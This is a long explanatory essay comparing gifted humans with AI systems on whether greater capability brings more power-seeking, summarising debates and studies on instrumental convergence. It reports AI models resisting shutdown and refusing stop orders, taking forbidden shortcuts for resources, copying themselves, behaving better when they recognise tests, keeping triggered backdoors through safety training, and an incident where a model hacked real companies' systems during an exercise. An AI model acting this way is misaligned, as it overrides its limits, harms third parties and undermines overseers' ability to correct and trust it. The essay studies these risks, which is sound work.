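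The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year earlier in a book extract, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that reasoning in human brains comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, but that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker has also pointed to a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this line on the website Human Progress, but adds that women still want to survive and won't let others tamper with their goals. So the example counts against an inborn link between intelligence and conquest, but not against one between intelligence and self-preservation.

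If Pinker and LeCun are right, an AI is less likely than a gifted person to want power for its own sake. The human studies can't test this, because everyone in them inherited a human brain. A correlation of 0.06 between ability and ambition measures how ambition varies with ability among these people, and it would be the same if everyone were twice as ambitious.

Evolution also gave people needs and feelings that limit their pursuit of power. Most of the profoundly gifted said family made life worth living. People also get tired, enjoy company and fear disgrace. A mind without an evolved drive to dominate might lack these restraints too.

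Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun and Zador that a machine can seek power without any drive for it. In an online exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1, the chance of being switched off is $q$, and the designers have attached a penalty $c$ to pressing the button. The robot should press it if

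$$1-c > 1-q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q>c$$

In Russell's example there is no penalty, so the robot presses the button however small the risk.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out the penalty, and that they could add new penalties when a machine misbehaved. Zador said that attacking humans would also be risky for the robot, because they might retaliate. Russell replied that companies give machines the wrong objective all the time. He cited Facebook, which LeCun had said once maximised clicks and later stopped. Nobody refuted Russell's arithmetic. They disagreed about whether designers will foresee every harmful shortcut and make $c$ large enough, which has little to do with where human ambition comes from. The evolutionary argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the appetite claim for AI, but not the means claim.

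### Is AI development more like breeding dogs?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will shape AI systems. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants spread more than others, and that successors inherit their predecessors' traits. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, and he expects competition between developers to weaken safety measures, so that the most selfish designs spread.

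Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped those dogs from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. On this view, the result depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to build and release, and they have good reason to discard any that seem deceitful or eager to dominate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive. It considers flattery a greater danger, since a system that agrees with everything may reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

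Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that even supervised breeding of AI could fail. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they point out that animal breeders selected for traits that left humans in control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its developers and escape.

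*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genetics. But a sheep can't work out what the breeder is looking for and pretend to have it, as an AI system might. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them. That is a fair objection to the idea that selection gradually builds up selfishness, but a system could acquire selfish motives in training instead.

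Developers can domesticate AI by selecting for obedience, as breeders do with animals, but nobody has bred gifted people this way. This makes AI less likely than gifted people to seek power, as long as developers stay in control and can tell a docile system from one that is pretending to be docile.

### How training could shape an AI's goals

Developers build most AI assistants in two stages. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards the behaviour they want, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

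In *The Persona Selection Model*, a research post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They gave a pretrained model the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice president's job. The model continued it by having David, who secretly wants the job, write a lukewarm reference, which required it to model ambition. Anthropic says in the post that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

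If this theory is right, AI picks up both ambition and restraint by imitating humans, and post-training influences which the assistant shows. An assistant modelled on a capable, conscientious professional might have about as little interest in ruling others as most of SMPY's participants seem to have. That would make the human record more relevant to AI than Pinker's and LeCun's argument implies.

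However, the characters in human writing are not a representative sample of humanity. Novels and history books cover conquerors far more than contented mathematicians, and science fiction is full of AIs that turn on their makers. When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal.

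An assistant's character can also change in ways that a person's rarely does. A few weeks of further training might give an AI a different outlook, whereas the values of SMPY's participants at 13 helped to predict their fields at 50. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. They suggest that the training made the assistant more like the kind of person who would sabotage code. The wider change did not appear when the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code.

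Developers can also use this effect to make a model behave better. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI wrote descriptions of 15 desirable traits, including honesty, openness to correction and protecting human agency. A language model turned them into realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as medicine and law, and each conversation had criteria for a good response. The researchers used these conversations for 5% of one model's reinforcement learning and compared that model with another that had the same amount of ordinary training.

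The model with the extra trait training did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In another experiment the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and cheating on programming tasks. It also kept more of its good behaviour than the ordinary model when researchers tried to train it to give bad medical advice.

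These results suggest that developers can discourage power-seeking more directly than any parent or school can. But the same study found that recent models were still relatively weak on openness to correction, one of the traits that matter most here. Good behaviour on one test is also a weak predictor of behaviour on another. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between alignment tests was about 0.11.

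Good scores don't reveal motives either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that two systems can behave identically in training for different reasons and then act very differently in use. Psychologists have a similar problem when they ask people about power, but SMPY's participants hadn't been trained to give modest answers, as an AI may have been.

### Does rewarding long tasks encourage the pursuit of means?

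Reinforcement learning on long tasks could work against the trait training. Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and that a single mistake ruins the result. If wider access to a company's computers would raise the figure for each step to 99%, the chance of finishing the whole task rises from 8% to 61%:

$$0.95^{50}\approx0.08, \qquad 0.99^{50}\approx0.61$$

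On a one-step task, the same access would add only four percentage points, which might not be worth the effort of getting it. Training on longer tasks is therefore more likely to reinforce the habit of gathering useful resources first, unless developers penalise it.

Crawford describes an experiment in which OpenAI had simulated players learn hide-and-seek over tens of millions of games, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. The hiders eventually learned to lock up every movable box and ramp before the seekers could use them. Crawford considers this weak evidence of danger, since the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them. But it shows that an agent can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it.

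*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports a similar suggestion from researchers at Palisade, a group that tests whether AI models resist being shut down. They think the resistance may come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, where the reward depends mainly on the final answer. A model could then learn to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle.

Training might even give an AI something like an appetite for what was at first only a means to an end. Our ancestors evolved to enjoy status because it helped them have children, so they didn't have to work out that it would. Reinforcement learning also selects behaviour by its results, so an AI that learned to acquire access could keep doing so even when access is useless. If so, the fact that AI systems never went through natural selection is less reassuring than Pinker and LeCun suggest.

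This outcome isn't guaranteed, because many different motives could earn the same rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists a desire for reward itself, almost any long-term goal, and a mix of habits that depend on the context. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a desire for reward is a natural candidate because it is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. An agent that wants reward might care little about power over people in general, but it would have a reason to control whoever gives out its rewards.

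Character training probably makes AI less likely than a gifted person to seek power, but reinforcement learning on long tasks probably makes it more likely. The larger effect may depend on how much of each kind of training a model gets. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* pointed to the AI 2027 scenario, in which developers eventually use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and this distorts the character the model learned earlier.

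### Beyond the human range

Even the profoundly gifted are only about four standard deviations above the human average. Even if power-seeking seems unrelated to ability within that range, the two might be related beyond it.

Ambition is the lesser concern. If it kept rising by 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, an agent 13 standard deviations above average in ability would be only about 0.8 standard deviations more ambitious than the average person, which is well within the normal human range.

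The means claim differs because the decision to try for power may depend on a threshold. In the earlier example, the chemist needed a one-in-three chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose an average person's odds of gaining some great power are 1 to 10,000, and those odds double with each standard deviation of ability.

| Standard deviations above average | Chance of success | Worth trying? |
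|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | No |
| 4 | 0.16% | No |
| 8 | 2.5% | No |
| 12 | 29% | No |
| 13 | 45% | Yes |

A researcher who studied only humans would conclude that ability doesn't affect whether agents like these try for power. That conclusion would hold for every human who has ever lived, but not for a sufficiently capable machine.

The numbers are invented, and 13 standard deviations of IQ has no clear meaning, because the scale only compares people with other people. Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He sees it as a collection of tools for different problems, and he thinks knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world, which takes time. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI that designed a faster chip would still need factories, energy and materials from around the world to make it. The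 odds of success could therefore level off long before they reached one in three.

Part of Pinker's case is out of date. In 2018 he described AI systems as idiot savants with little ability to solve problems they were not set up for, but today's models can write programs, prove theorems and discuss both. Naam's point about factories still holds, although an AI with human help might not have to build them itself.

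#### Gorillas and orangutans

Comparisons between species cover a wider range of intelligence than comparisons between people. Russell's gorilla problem is that humans could come to depend on the goodwill of machines, as gorillas now depend on the goodwill of humans, their cleverer relatives. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, and attribute this dominance to intelligence. Among Swedish men, by contrast, ability was only one of several things that helped people become chief executives. Intelligence could therefore be decisive between species even if it matters only moderately between individuals.

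But the gorilla comparison rests on a single case, and humans differ from gorillas in language and culture as well as in individual intelligence. Boudry and Friederich stress collective intelligence, and a human alone in a forest has little power over other animals. Humans also did most of the harm to gorillas by clearing forests for their own purposes, without wanting to rule them. The comparison therefore supports the success claim and, to some extent, the means claim, but not the appetite claim.

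Zador and LeCun use other species to argue the opposite. Orangutans are very intelligent but live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who are presumably about as intelligent, fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This is good evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance.

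In the 2019 debate, LeCun also argued that if instrumental goals influenced behaviour as strongly as inborn ones, orangutans, which are clever, would try to dominate one another. But an orangutan can't plan years ahead, and it would gain little from ruling other orangutans that it rarely meets. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence about a machine that can make long plans and has a use for other people's resources.

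A wider range of abilities probably makes an AI more likely to seek power as a means to its other goals, because the attempt is more likely to succeed. Comparisons between individual people or between species don't show how large this effect would be.

### One life or many copies

A gifted person who goes into politics gives up evenings, research and time with her children. An AI may be able to pursue power while giving up almost none of these things, because a company can run one copy in a laboratory and another in a government ministry.

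Copies also change the odds. If 100 copies each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$$

But the same arithmetic applies to getting caught. If each attempt also had a 10% chance of being detected, somebody would almost certainly notice at least one. Developers might then retrain or withdraw every copy, whereas voters who catch one dishonest mayor don't dismiss all the others. An AI that cared about its copies, or about a goal they all shared, would have good reason to be careful.

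The copies might not share any lasting goal. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says an AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand, do a short task and disappear, "with no persistent, unified entity" behind them. Writing on Human Progress, Boudry compares AI goals to those of a chess program, which doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate. He argues that designers should always make goals conditional, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and remains open to new instructions. A gifted person can't easily live this way, since her ambitions last for decades and she remembers her setbacks.

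That is a strong reason to expect less power-seeking from systems that only answer questions or do short tasks, but a weaker one for AI agents that work on their own for long periods. One reader replied to Boudry that agents already pursue goals, and that the length of the tasks they can handle has been doubling about every seven months. Designers also can't write a conditional goal directly into a language model, as they could with a chess program, so they have to train the model and then check whether it learned what they intended.

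Developers have more control over an AI than anybody has over a gifted person. LeCun thinks this will make machines much easier to manage, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while schools and laws can only influence a human from outside. But the same control gives an AI with lasting goals a reason to seek power so that it can protect those goals from retraining, a reason few gifted people have ever had.

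So oversight makes an attempt less likely to succeed but may give an AI more reason to make one. Its overall effect depends on how reliable it is. An AI has little to gain by trying if it expects developers to catch it, but one that expects to be replaced next month and sees a gap in supervision risks little.

### Different talents

Tests of reasoning miss much of what a politician or chief executive needs. AI systems' abilities are uneven too, and a system that scores highly in mathematics or coding may not be able to run an organisation or keep people's trust for years.

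But the same talent can be more useful to an AI than to a person. A gifted programmer can't use code to get a second body or more hours in the day, but an AI that can break into computers could in principle gain processing power and places to run copies of itself, which are useful for almost any goal. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. A mathematician who wants power needs the support of parties, boards and voters. An AI with software skills might gain some power without that support, although it would still need human cooperation for anything that requires factories, soldiers or legal authority.

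Human test scores may therefore understate how useful technical ability would be to an AI that wanted power. They could also overstate it, because a person with a very high SAT score usually also has ordinary common sense and social experience, which an AI with the same score might lack.

### Which human findings carry over?

The finding that very able people often have little interest in power applies best to AI. It shows that high intelligence can exist without a strong desire for power, and nothing about machines makes the two inseparable. The variety of goals among SMPY's participants applies for the same reason. Two AI systems with equal scores could have quite different goals, so a developer who knows only how capable a system is knows little about what it will try to do.

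The correlations found in humans do not carry over to AI. The correlation of 0.06 between ability and ambition depends on human genes, families and schools. In an AI, one training process may produce both the ability to finish long tasks and the tendency to gather resources for them, so the two could be much more closely linked. Careful character training could also make the correlation negative.

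The contentment of gifted adults is an even less reliable guide, because an AI would be similarly content only if its training gave it goals that ordinary success could satisfy.

The chemist's reasons for not trying, such as poor odds, should apply to any agent that plans, whether or not it evolved. But developers can't count on the odds staying poor, because they keep making AI systems more capable and giving them more access. The Swedish mayors had to persuade parties and voters to give them authority, whereas a company may give an AI authority over its accounts or computers simply because the AI does the work well.

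## Do more capable AI models seek power more?

The correlations found in humans provide little evidence about AI, so researchers have to look for a link between ability and power-seeking in the models themselves. They can put twenty models in the same situation, change one detail and repeat the experiment thousands of times, which nobody could do with Terman's participants. But developers train their models to behave well, some more thoroughly than others, so a difference in power-seeking between two models may come from this training and have little to do with their ability.

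### What do models say they want?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They used each model's choices to estimate a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. They measured each model's capability by its accuracy on a general knowledge test.

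The more capable models had more consistent preferences. Someone with inconsistent preferences might prefer a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like this. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

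Mazeika and colleagues rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and correlated the ratings with the models' utilities. For non-coercive power, the correlation was moderately high, but no higher in more capable models. For power that relied on physical force, the correlation became strongly negative as capability rose, although some capable models still favoured such outcomes. These results contradict the claim that the appetite for power grows with capability, and they test it more directly than anything in the human record.

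The evidence for the means claim is stronger. In 20 small scenarios, the models ranked two starting points and two possible endings. One starting point might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. The larger a model was, the more closely the value it gave each starting point matched where that point was likely to lead. More capable models therefore seem better at identifying what is useful for reaching a given outcome, as Bostrom's argument assumes.

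More capable models were also less willing to have their values changed, whereas people often let their goals drift. But some of this trend may arise because more capable models choose more consistently, since a model that chooses partly at random can't show a strong dislike of anything.

Preferences of this kind may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. Utilities estimated from some of a model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman promised that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. AI judges that could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of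 the time, no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do their best, their work won 76.8% of its comparisons.

We would start to doubt a man who said he longed for promotion but never worked harder to get it. However, the sponsor offered only to save lives or support policies, never to give the models money or influence of their own. The models also may not have believed in the sponsor. The promises did have some effect, since the models wrote worse when the cause was harmful.

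### How often do models take more than a task needs?

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge looked for attempts to gain resources or access, avoid oversight or resist shutdown beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. The researchers also scored how often each model refused a genuine order to abandon its work, but they did not count these refusals as power-seeking.

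| Model | Power-seeking | Refusal to stop (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Three developers had two models in the test, and each time the lighter, cheaper model scored lower in both columns. This could reflect a link with capability, but with only three pairs, chance alone would produce the pattern in a given column one time in eight. The transcripts also suggest more ordinary explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started tasks before anyone had assigned them, guessing the instructions from the task names. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 refused to stop because they thought the order was a trick. Grok 4 Fast had a clean record because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns.

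Power-seeking seems to depend a good deal on persistence. The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks on which a model spent 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. A model that keeps trying has more opportunities to overstep. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, which completed the most tasks, had a rate of only about 1%. When the researchers threatened to terminate models that failed too many tasks, the overall rate of power-seeking did not rise. Opus openly went back and fixed its earlier failures, a benign form of self-preservation.

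*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether models overstep because it is useful. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to slow down because the team is short of credits. The model can take credits from another team, but company policy requires the finance department's approval. Across seven tasks with such shortcuts, ten models took them in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

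The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts when an honest solution was available, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked that solution. Telling them that success was critical had no effect. In a version where policy allowed the shortcut, the models took it 17 times in 210 if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. They had usually tried the official route first. These results fit the means claim, since the models took extra resources mainly when the task gave them a reason to.

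But the means claim also predicts that more capable models will do this more, and the results go against that. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in 16.7% of attempts and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash in 17.3%. Lack of skill can't explain the difference, because the ten models finished 98.9% of the tasks that had an honest solution. When GPT-5.5 was short of credits and had no approved way to get more, it reported the problem and left the task unfinished. Who built a model seems to matter more here than how capable it is.

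In the largest comparison, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute sorted 23 models into four groups by capability and collected 628,653 responses in 11 workplace scenarios. In one scenario, an AI assistant could hide a message recommending that the company stop using it. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios. Six would matter to an agent working out how to achieve its goals, such as whether the misbehaviour would succeed and whether a human would review it. The other six included the date and general instructions about how to behave.

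Järviniemi and colleagues found that the strategic features explained about half of what the 12 features could explain together, with no clear trend from the least to the most capable group. If more capable models were more calculating, that share should have risen. Whether the misbehaviour would succeed made little difference. This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where usefulness mattered a lot. One possible reason is that the shortcuts there finished the job the user had assigned, whereas in several of the British scenarios the misbehaviour would protect the model itself or other AIs. Another is that Järviniemi and colleagues conveyed the chance of success more subtly than most of the other features.

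They did find some evidence that more capable models react more strongly when their goals conflict with those of humans. The effects were particularly large for recent Claude models, especially in a scenario where misbehaviour meant not sending an email the user had requested. But the models often held the email back to ask the user for clarification, which does not look like an attempt to gain power.

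### Does reinforcement learning make models more power-seeking?

Finished models differ in more than ability, so it helps to follow a single model through its training. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson gave these scenarios to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

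An AI judge found instrumental reasoning in 25% of OLMo-3's responses after the model was trained on example answers, and in 38% after it was then trained on preferred and rejected answers. The share reached 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 12% by the end. This large overall fall during reinforcement learning is the opposite of what we would expect from Palisade's suggestion that rewarding correct answers teaches models to resist shutdown.

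A larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, scored higher than the small one both before and after, falling from 36% to 22%. At the end it showed instrumental reasoning in 17 scenarios, compared with 9 for the small model, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

These percentages are shaky. A second AI judge agreed with the original judge on only about 69% of answers on average, and on about 55% near the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason longer, so the later versions may sometimes have reached the limit before describing a plan. The responses also only describe plans, which is much easier than carrying them out.

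### Do capable models pursue anything consistently?

An agent can't make much use of power unless it keeps the same goal for long enough. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, doubted that intelligence brings such consistency, since humans are the cleverest animals and also, in his words, "a hot mess". He asked five scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six to rank them by coherence, meaning how well an entity's behaviour fits a single, fixed set of goals. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to be ranked as less coherent.

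The judges disagreed widely about coherence, and the survey is interesting mainly for the debate it started. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of the crow's actions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, made a similar point about a ball rolling downhill, whose behaviour is easy to describe as minimising its potential energy. The commenter added that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a hot mess.

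Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the judges with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into a systematic part and a random part:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 100, a model that always says 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 1. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal should make errors like the first model's.

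Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. As Qwen3 models increased in size, this share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. They expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

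The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and variance falls from 40 to 20, the total error drops from 100 to 30, yet incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition, and that the study more or less assumes away deceptive schemers. A model with a hidden goal would presumably answer science questions correctly and leave no error to analyse. Hägele and colleagues also worry that systematic error would dominate in capable models if developers rewarded the wrong thing. So the study gives some reason to doubt that capable models will drift into pursuing a wrong goal by accident, but much less reason to doubt that training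 could teach them one.

### Ambition, means or poor judgement?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked the model to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money, opened an account, published harmful software and gained access to a security company's database.

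Omohundro's chess robot would seek things like money, accounts and access, and Mythos 5 sought them for an equally narrow purpose. Anthropic found no sign of ambition. The models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other models or tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop the task.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and if it had been right, it would have harmed nobody. But Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased in favour of carrying on, which suggests more than poor judgement. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only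 when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour was more excusable. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as within the exercise's scope, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

The most likely explanation is that the models were seeking the means to finish a task, and that they misjudged their situation partly because judging it correctly would have meant giving up. People do this too. A manager who badly wants a merger, for example, may find the warnings against it unconvincing. A model can therefore do serious harm while pursuing resources, even if it has no desire for power.

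The newer models did somewhat better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training may be responsible, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right this time, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% rate is. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

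### How far can we trust the tests?

Some scenarios come close to asking for the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one InstrumentalEval task, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and its instructions are to include any steps that people may not immediately notice. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, discusses an experiment in which models played chess against a very strong program and sometimes cheated, especially after learning that they could not win by normal play. Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged power-seeking in all 40 runs. This confirms that the judge can recognise obvious power-seeking, but it also shows that a model may seek power simply because it was told to.

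In more realistic tests, models rarely misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour at first, so they altered their scenarios until some appeared. This can create false patterns. Suppose that researchers keep adjusting a scenario in which a company threatens to replace an AI, and stop when the AI happens to misbehave in 5 of 20 trials. If they then remove the threat and run 20 more trials, the AI will probably misbehave less often even if the threat had no effect, and the drop will look like proof that the threat mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying out their changes on random models and random versions of each scenario.

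Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of recognition in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but Järviniemi and colleagues found high rates in recent Claude models, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If more capable models recognise tests more often, the tests could hide a real link between capability and misbehaviour. Suppose a weak model never recognises a test and misbehaves 4% of the time. A strong model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, but it recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 0.4 × 8%, or 3.2%, so it looks safer. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, since a model may misbehave because it thinks the situation isn't real.

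Training against power-seeking creates a similar problem, because it may remove any link between power-seeking and capability or only hide it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much training it took to correct undesirable answers in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For risky dispositions that the models stated in two-choice questions, the computing power needed grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.48, so a model 100 times as large needed about nine times as much. It is encouraging that the computing power needed grew more slowly than model size, although the trend was steeper among the larger models.

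Canale also planted a bad habit that appeared only after a particular trigger. Training aimed at the trigger removed the habit quickly, but general safety training left it in place at four of the five model sizes. Testers who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed the habit. A low rate of power-seeking in a well-trained model could mean the tendency is gone, or that nobody has yet tried the situation that brings it out.

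### How do models compare with people?

Models and people look fairly similar on the claim that appetite for power grows with intelligence. Ambition and dominance rise only slightly with intelligence in people. Models' stated liking for power doesn't rise with capability, and their stated liking for coercive power falls. The resemblance may not mean much, because developers train assistants not to express a wish for power and could presumably train them to express one.

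Models provide better evidence on the means claim than people, because researchers can give several models the same goal and change only how useful extra resources would be. Models overstep more when it helps with the task, and larger models seem better at predicting what leads to what. But there is no consistent evidence that this makes them take more resources. The three pairs in *SysAdmin* hint that it does, while the clean records of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in *Instrumental Choices* suggest that good training can outweigh any such effect.

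The gifted chemist didn't seek a ministry because her odds were poor and she had a pleasant alternative. GPT-5.5 probably left its task unfinished because it was trained to respect the rules and report the problem. A model trained this way might hold back even when it has an excellent opportunity, while the chemist might not, but this depends on whether its training covers the situation. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the incidents of 2026. The tasks in these studies were also short and offered little power worth having, so they can't show what a model would do with a real chance to gain a great deal of it.

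The success claim is about how much power models of different ability obtain when they try, and none of the studies measures that. Still, the claim is easy to believe for power that depends on technical skill. The runs in the Claude incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 got into a real company's database after several failed attempts. Grok 4 Fast tended to give up after five turns, and a model that did so would not have got that far.
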